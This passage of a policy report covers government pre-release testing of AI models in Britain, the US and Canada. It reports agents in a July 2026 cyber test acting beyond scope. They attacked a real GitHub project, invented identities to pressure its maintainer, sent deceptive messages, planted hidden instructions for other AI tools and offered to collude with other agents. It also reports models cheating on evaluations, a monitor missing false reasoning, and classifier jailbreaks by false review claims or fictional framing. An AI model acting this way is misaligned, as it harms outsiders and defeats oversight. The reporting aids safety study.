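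The companies were slow to follow through. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but Politico reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let it do so. Google DeepMind had given it some access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. The objection was reasonable because the burden of cooperating (C in the earlier decision rule) grows with each government that wants its own tests.

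In May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or release it. They also agreed to consider, "as appropriate", evaluations by independent testers, their home governments and other bodies those governments thought suitable. An American company could therefore honour the Seoul commitments without sending AISI anything.

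Access improved later that year, probably in part because Britain and the United States had begun to work together. Their institutes had agreed in April to develop tests jointly and share access to models, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. A company already cooperating with its own government could now include Britain with little extra effort. Anthropic gave the British institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings in November and December.

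Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025. His statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), limited its work to serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and left bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. The narrower scope may have made British testing easier for American companies to accept. Kyle also said AISI would test models "wherever they come from" and share its research with Britain's allies.

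Britain then signed memoranda of understanding (written statements of intended cooperation) with several developers. The first was the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Agreements with OpenAI, the Canadian company Cohere and Google DeepMind followed within the year. AISI has said that the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with it.

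Testing is only a small part of these documents. OpenAI describes its commitments as non-binding promises to explore how government and business could use its models, where to build data centres and other infrastructure, and how to expand its partnership with AISI. The relevant section of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* commits both sides to understanding the models' capabilities and security risks better, and to reducing those risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The section contains no promise to provide any model before release, no deadline for doing so, and no rules about what AISI may publish or who pays if a test harms someone.

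AISI's parent department is the other party to the memorandum with Anthropic. The department hopes to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve public services, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services*. It is therefore both a potential customer of the company and the examiner of its products, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. AISI has published many results that are unfavorable to its partners, which is some evidence that it has resisted that pressure.

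The working terms for tests are in other arrangements. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute has "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House interrupted access in September 2026, but AISI was testing recent models again in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

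### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, shows how an evaluation works. AISI first chooses a model. In its first year, it focused on systems that were likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models available, and Mythos Preview easily met that standard. AISI has not said when it asked Anthropic for the model or what conditions Anthropic set.

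Testers usually send tasks to a model over the internet while the developer keeps the trained parameters on its own computers. AISI therefore learns about a model mostly by watching what it does, whereas the analysts in Banbury could read Huawei's source code. Developers sometimes let AISI see more than the public can, such as the full text a model generates while working through a problem.

Developers normally protect a public model with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report*, its account of the July 2026 incident, explains that AISI can switch off the cyber classifiers as "a trusted testing partner". It does this to measure the most a model can do. If the classifiers stayed on, a low score might mean only that they had blocked the attempt, and an attacker who got around them could do much more. To test the safeguards themselves, AISI has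 to leave them on and try to defeat them.

AISI tested Mythos Preview in two parts, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

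The second part used cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network and requires 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

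Ten attempts are too few to measure the model's success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The test may have made the model look more dangerous than it was, because the ranges lacked some of the defences that real companies have, such as staff who respond to alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The test may also have understated the danger, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and performance was still improving at that limit.

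AISI then reports its findings to the developer. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, developers can use these findings to strengthen their safeguards before a wider release. They could retrain the model, adjust the classifiers, limit access to the model, or do nothing. AISI has not disclosed what it told Anthropic about Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. No public evidence connects that decision to AISI's results.

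AISI published the scores, a description of the method and its limits, and advice for British organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. The results went out of date within weeks. In AISI's May tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). AISI had to build harder ranges, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used that range. AISI called the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post.

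### Did developers change their safeguards?

The clearest public cases date from 2025. In September of that year, Anthropic said that British and American government testers had fooled early versions of its classifiers, for example by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a conversation. Anthropic fixed these weaknesses. The testers also disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. This gave them a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

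OpenAI gave a similar account of its work with AISI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its software, policies or classifiers in response to some of them.

These are good examples of informal oversight producing a specific change. As with the faults that Huawei repaired one at a time, the testers could demonstrate each weakness and then check whether the fix worked. But both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in appearing responsive, and Anthropic did not separate AISI's findings from those of the American testers. Nobody has published a list of the findings that developers rejected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but that count does not show how many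 were fixed.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an older one. Each model worked as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They stopped every run within an hour.

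Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI later counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

In the worst sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into the GitHub project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people, planted hidden instructions for other AI tools, and left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

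AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, as was its standard practice in cyber tests, so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. The agents therefore did not break out of a sealed test environment. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved.

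Some tasks were also misconfigured, and in some runs the instructions implied that the agent could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. This may have encouraged agents to attack outsiders, but it does not fully explain the attacks, because some also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

AISI had no dedicated system for monitoring the agents as they worked. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and a general security system detected the unusual traffic about three days later. Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", which is true only of the hour after the alert.

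On July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI published research reporting that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI therefore had some warning and a good reason to limit which systems the models could reach, although cheating on a test is different from attacking a third party, and AISI said it had not expected behaviour this severe.

### Disclosure and review

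AISI disclosed the incident on August 4, a week after discovering it. It told GitHub first, and GitHub helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designed tests. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work.

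AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour on October 23. They had agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), examined whether the model had attacked because it mistook real people for characters in a simulation. The researchers replayed the incident from a point just before the attack, simulating every tool so that nothing could reach the real internet. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

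After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued to attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. A mistake about who was real therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. The researchers think the model may have engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding bad arguments for whatever helped it finish the task. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

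The model therefore contributed to the incident, as did AISI's mistakes. According to Kumari, when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

An outside review would be valuable because AISI and Anthropic each had a reputation to protect. In August, AISI announced that it intended to work with METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent investigation. AISI was still negotiating the scope of the review at the time, so the organisation under review had a say in what the reviewers would examine. AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR in October, but by early December METR did not appear to have published its review. METR also agreed to investigate four other incidents involving Claude models, but Anthropic has said that AISI's was not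 among them.

### Who is responsible for a dangerous test?

Anthropic first called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The company also promised its own investigation. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* reported that both developers objected that the test conditions did not represent normal use, and that OpenAI promised to help strengthen evaluation standards. Axios quoted a very similar OpenAI statement about a different incident, at the private testing company Irregular, so OpenAI may not have been responding to AISI's test in particular.

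The developers were right about the conditions, but they had let AISI run the models without cyber classifiers. The maintainer of the GitHub project had not agreed to anything, and whether the model was on public sale would have made no difference to them.

Anthropic later accepted that the model was part of the problem. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the company said that its usual safeguards would have flagged the behaviour, but that the failures pointed to "wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluation settings". Monitors may be unreliable, however. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's own earlier incidents because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

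AISI and Anthropic share responsibility for the incident, but AISI bears more of it because it had the most control over the immediate danger. Whatever the model's faults, AISI could have prevented the incident by restricting internet access, without Anthropic's help. Anthropic had more control over how the model behaved once it was online and knew more about how it had trained the model.

The agreement between a tester and a developer should specify who is responsible for containing the model, monitoring it and warning outsiders. An unnamed source told Axios that in some of that summer's incidents, the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about tests with internet access. AISI's private arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI may have covered these points, but they did not prevent the incident.

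Someone harmed by such a test would have an uncertain legal claim. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people to sue British government departments for negligence, but a foreign programmer would have to show that AISI owed them a duty of care, and English courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. If the programmer sued at home instead, state immunity, which generally protects one country from the courts of another, might stop the case. If the programmer sued Anthropic, the company could argue that AISI had chosen the test conditions.

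## How does Washington control who may test American models?

AISI's arrangements are with the developers, but in 2026 the US government began deciding when foreign testers could use new American models. It issued one binding order in June and otherwise relied on requests that the companies could in principle have refused.

### CAISI's mandate abroad

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI's work includes signing voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and representing American interests internationally "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

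CAISI therefore tests models alongside AISI while defending their developers against foreign rules. These roles need not conflict, because AISI cannot regulate anyone and a joint test may spare a developer a second one. But AISI's findings can help people in Britain who want compulsory testing, so CAISI's cooperation might strengthen the case for the kind of rule it is supposed to resist.

In May 2026, British access to American models still looked secure. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that had received Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

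### A first look for American agencies

President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models before anyone else. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether its model is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or required permission before release.

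A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The length of the American review matters to AISI even though the order does not mention foreign testers. SecureBio had 22 days between first using GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's public release. If AISI counts as one of the other partners and has to wait until the American agencies finish, a developer that wanted to give it the same 22 days after a full review would have to hold back a finished model for 52 days, or for 112 days under the May draft. Few companies in a close race would want to wait that long. A developer could shorten or skip the British test, and AISI would lose its chance to find faults before release even though Washington had not forbidden the test.

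RUSI objected to the secrecy of the threshold, pointing out that the EU's AI Office at least draws its powers from a published law. Keeping the test itself secret may be justified, since a developer that knew the details could tune a model to score just below the threshold. The case for also keeping the rules for using the system secret seems weaker. In September the administration declined to publish its AI security framework, and prominent organisations on the left and right asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

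### The export order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order also shut out cyber defenders at international partners,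 as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted. As worded, it would have covered AISI's British staff too.

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counters that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

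Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its own evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mentions a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. But a ban based on nationality is a crude answer to either problem, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and a vetted British tester is not an unauthorised user.

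The government relaxed the order in stages, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifting the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His wording confirms that the June directive was a legal restriction, which Anthropic could not simply decline. It also included "deemed exports", the American legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

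American officials can punish Anthropic at home if it serves a foreign user without a licence, so Washington needs no power abroad to enforce these controls.

Anthropic also promised to give designated American agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for the tests. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Lutnick's letter linked the end of the restrictions to commitments by Anthropic. The executive order had made early access voluntary, but within a month Anthropic had expanded its offer of access while negotiating an end to a ban.

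On June 26, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any formal prohibition, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*. The Commerce Department cleared the models for public release on July 9, and British users got access on Washington's schedule, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). In the earlier decision rule, the order against Anthropic raised p, the chance of retaliation that executives at other developers would expect after refusing. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its newest products for two weeks, though it may have agreed for its own reasons.

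### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by late July, so the June order did not shut it out for long. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on September 1 without giving it to AISI beforehand. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, while comparable American organisations did get access.

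AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed the matter in a letter published that month. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. In its announcement, Anthropic also limited the model to American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access. It did not say who had decided on the limit.

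On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. A senior official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

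This policy may explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, and some later news reports treated it as the explanation. But at about the same time, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either American agencies had already finished with that model, or officials were applying the policy less consistently than the official quoted by Politico suggested. The European Union's access was just as uneven. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 on September 10, after months of talks, but not Mythos 5.1. ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra, according to MLex.

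Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro understood the request to cover these models. AISI could presumably still use them as an ordinary customer, but that access would not have let it report weaknesses before the public could exploit them, or test the models without their classifiers.

Unlike the June directive, the September request had no publicly known legal force. Washington therefore used informal means to block informal foreign oversight. AISI asked the companies for their models and the White House asked them to wait, but neither cited a law that required them to agree. The companies had far more to fear from Washington, which had shut down Fable 5 in an afternoon.

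The informality also made the decision hard to contest. An export order gives a company a document to show its lawyers, its customers and Congress, although American law sharply limits what courts can review. The September request gave AISI nothing to appeal, and the public learned of it through a leak.

### How Britain got its access back

On October 12, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He had lobbied the White House to change course, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cited The Telegraph. Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

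He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September reports had named OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model was weak evidence that the block had ended. AISI's later pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was much stronger evidence.

Neither government appears to have published what they agreed. It is unclear whether American agencies still test models first or the two countries now test at the same time, and whether the arrangement covers models like Mythos 5.1 that a developer never offers to the general public. When a reporter asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

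### The American case

The main American argument for limiting access is security. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and officials want time to repair those systems before sharing the model with partners. The model's findings could also leak from each additional organisation with access. AISI's July incident would have supported the argument, but the official quoted in September did not mention it.

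The United States also aims to stay ahead of China in the longer term. CEPA, a Washington think tank, sees the June order as a response to the disappointing results of chip export controls. China had found other ways to get computing power, so the United States extended its controls to the models themselves.

Both arguments are stronger against selling a model widely than against letting AISI test it, because the model usually stays on the developer's computers during testing and AISI works for a close intelligence ally. The arguments make a short American head start easy to defend, but not an open-ended delay, especially if the model has already gone to dozens of companies.

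Officials also want to protect American companies from foreign control. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, predicted on LinkedIn that there would be more exclusions like that of Mythos 5.1. He argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. Officials who hold that view could see a network of foreign institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Prime Minister Andy Burnham may have added to this suspicion in September, when he promoted AISI and a single set of global principles for AI at the United Nations. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

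### British and European objections

The British government criticised neither the White House nor Anthropic, saying only that the risks crossed borders and that no country could tackle them alone. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. The Star put AISI's government funding at £360 million, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The figures may cover different periods, and the National Security Agency and other American bodies also test models. Still, excluding AISI removes a well-funded second opinion, and testers from both countries had helped Anthropic find weaknesses in its classifiers in 2025.

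Members of Parliament worried more about dependence. On July 7 the House of Commons published the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), which warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The government's policy was to rely on leverage, on the view that Britain does not need to own every layer of a technology if it has something its partners want. The committee thought the American restrictions exposed the weakness of that policy, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners". The committee asked ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability against reliance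 on allies, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

The treatment of AISI that autumn was a fair test of the leverage policy, with mixed results. Britain had built the best-funded government testing body in the world, and a request from the White House was enough to interrupt its work. But Britain regained access within weeks, which a country with nothing to offer might not have managed.

Other countries had less to bargain with. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, described a meeting in Seoul where delegates asked for earlier information from Washington before any similar action (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). RUSI warned that such restrictions would push European governments to build their own models and poorer countries to rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If that happened, American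 officials would have less influence over the models people abroad used.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded instead that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law might have helped in September, because OpenAI could have told the White House that it had a legal duty to let AISI test its models. It would have been much less useful in June, because Anthropic would have had to break either British or American law unless the two governments had agreed on access in advance.

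### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public.

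Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery in a briefing from the United States, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency confirmed that the weaknesses were new and valid and affected algorithms in current use.

It made sense to tell very few people at first, because anyone who learned the methods might be able to use them. The British agency vouched for the finding in public, which suggests that the Americans shared a fair amount of detail. But a briefing contains only what the other government chooses to share. When AISI tests a model itself, it chooses the tasks and sees the results before Washington decides what to tell Britain.

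## What happened when Canada sought answers from OpenAI?

In February 2026, Canada asked OpenAI to explain why it had decided not to tell the police about a user who had written to ChatGPT about violence. Unlike Britain, which asks developers for unreleased models, Canada was asking about a decision the company had already made. Hayes argued in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that American companies made such safety decisions alone and that no Canadian regulator had the power to scrutinise them. Ministers relied instead on public anger and the threat of a new law.

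OpenAI banned the user's account in June 2025. On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She wounded another 27, according to ABC Color.

OpenAI described the ban in a letter to ministers from its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026). She wrote that an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to report it to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was OpenAI's threshold for reporting, so they closed the account without reporting it. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, and it gave the police that one too.

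### Two meetings and a letter

Canadians learned of the ban from The Wall Street Journal later in February. AI minister Evan Solomon then summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, as Osman reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (2026). The summons had no evident legal force, but senior staff came on February 24 and met Solomon and the ministers of justice, public safety and culture. The ministers were disappointed that OpenAI offered no concrete changes, and justice minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

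In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts for Canadian police, which the ministers had requested, and local helplines for users in distress. She said OpenAI would improve its detection of banned users who return and work with the Canadian government on its criteria for reporting people to the police. She added that under its current criteria, the company would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

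O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The new criteria allow for users who may be about to commit violence but have not discussed the target, means and timing. She did not say when they took effect. The ministers' pressure clearly produced the police contacts, but this last change, the most important one, may have been under way before the shooting.

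Solomon responded that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the changes "cold comfort" and said that companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds. On March 4, Solomon held a video call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then announced what Altman had agreed to do. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that much of this was already in the letter.

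| Subject | OpenAI's letter, February 26 | Solomon's account of the call, March 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Direct contacts with Canadian police | A direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force |
| Users in distress | Referral to local helplines | Referral to local support services |
| Banned users who return | Better detection | A report on the new detection systems |
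| Canadian experts | Help with the criteria for reporting users | OpenAI to assess how they could help review high-risk cases |
| Past cases | No commitment | A review of flagged cases under the new criteria, with reports to the RCMP |

The review of past cases was the most valuable addition, because it could identify other people whom OpenAI should have reported. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon wanted the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said Altman had told him this was already under way. OpenAI would not comment to Osman on the request, and its spokesperson's reply to BetaKit mentioned the reporting criteria and local context but did not confirm the review. Neither side appears to have published how many cases OpenAI rechecked or passed to the police, so outsiders cannot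 tell whether the review took place.

The promise about experts was also weaker than it first sounded. CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported that Solomon said Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into OpenAI's safety office. But according to the minister's written statement, summarised in Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), the company had committed only to assessing how to include them.

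### The Canadian institute's review

Solomon also said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, to examine OpenAI's work and advise his office. News reports differed on what the institute would examine. BetaKit said it was the company's report on its new detection systems, Osman said it was the new safety protocols, and Global News said it was OpenAI's model. The difference matters because an institute can't judge how a company decides whom to report with access to the model alone. It also needs the company's internal rules and preferably a sample of past decisions.

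The Canadian AI Safety Institute describes its work as research, joint testing with other countries, and guidance for developers, users and the public. It does not mention investigating companies or any power to demand documents, so it would see only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

On April 10, Solomon said that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On April 30, he said the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", including sensitive information about algorithms. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* quoted him calling the talks "probably a little beyond negotiating". The institute may have received some documents by April 10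 and then bargained over the rest, but then it did not yet have access to everything.

The institute does not appear to have published a report on OpenAI by early December 2026, and there is no public sign that it delivered one to the minister. In July its website listed no such review. A confidential report may exist, and parts of it might have to stay secret because a detailed account of what triggers a call to the police could help a person planning violence. The government could still say whether the review is finished, what the institute saw and whether OpenAI kept its promises.

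### What came out by other routes

In September the American magazine Mother Jones published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. It reported that she had used her second account to ask about violence after the ban, and that the chatbot had explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. In one exchange, it refused a request about an attack, then answered when she called the attack hypothetical. Solomon said the revelations raised serious questions about how OpenAI had responded to warning signs. ABC Color reported that he had not known the specific content of the conversations until then.

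The ministers had focused on when OpenAI should call the police. The published conversations raised a separate problem with how ChatGPT had answered her, and the government had negotiated its list of promises without seeing those answers. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had also refused to show the conversations to British Columbia's officials.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner legally ordered OpenAI to produce information after the company did not comply with an informal request. The commissioner's office made that request in February, asking about OpenAI's policies and its chatbot's interactions with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The office opened an investigation in June and issued the order in September. OpenAI then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of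 Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Canadian privacy regulators had already set out a legal basis for such an order. In May, after a separate three-year investigation of OpenAI, the federal regulator and three provincial ones concluded that they had jurisdiction over a company with users in Canada even if it had no physical presence there, according to Mondaq's *Actionable Privacy Practice Takeaways From The Joint Investigation Of OpenAI*. By the end of October, OpenAI still had not produced all the documents covered by the commissioner's order. But it now had to give a judge its reasons for withholding them, whereas it could ignore the February request without legal consequence.

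OpenAI therefore agreed within days to police contacts and helplines, which burdened it little, but resisted handing over records that might help people suing it. The records had a much higher C in the earlier decision rule. The company could also cite the continuing police investigation and users' privacy as reasons to withhold them, as it later did in court.

### Which country's courts?

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, according to The New York Times (2026). Altman apologised to the town that month, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). Survivors and witnesses filed 30 more suits at the start of September, which Eby blamed on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press'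 *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

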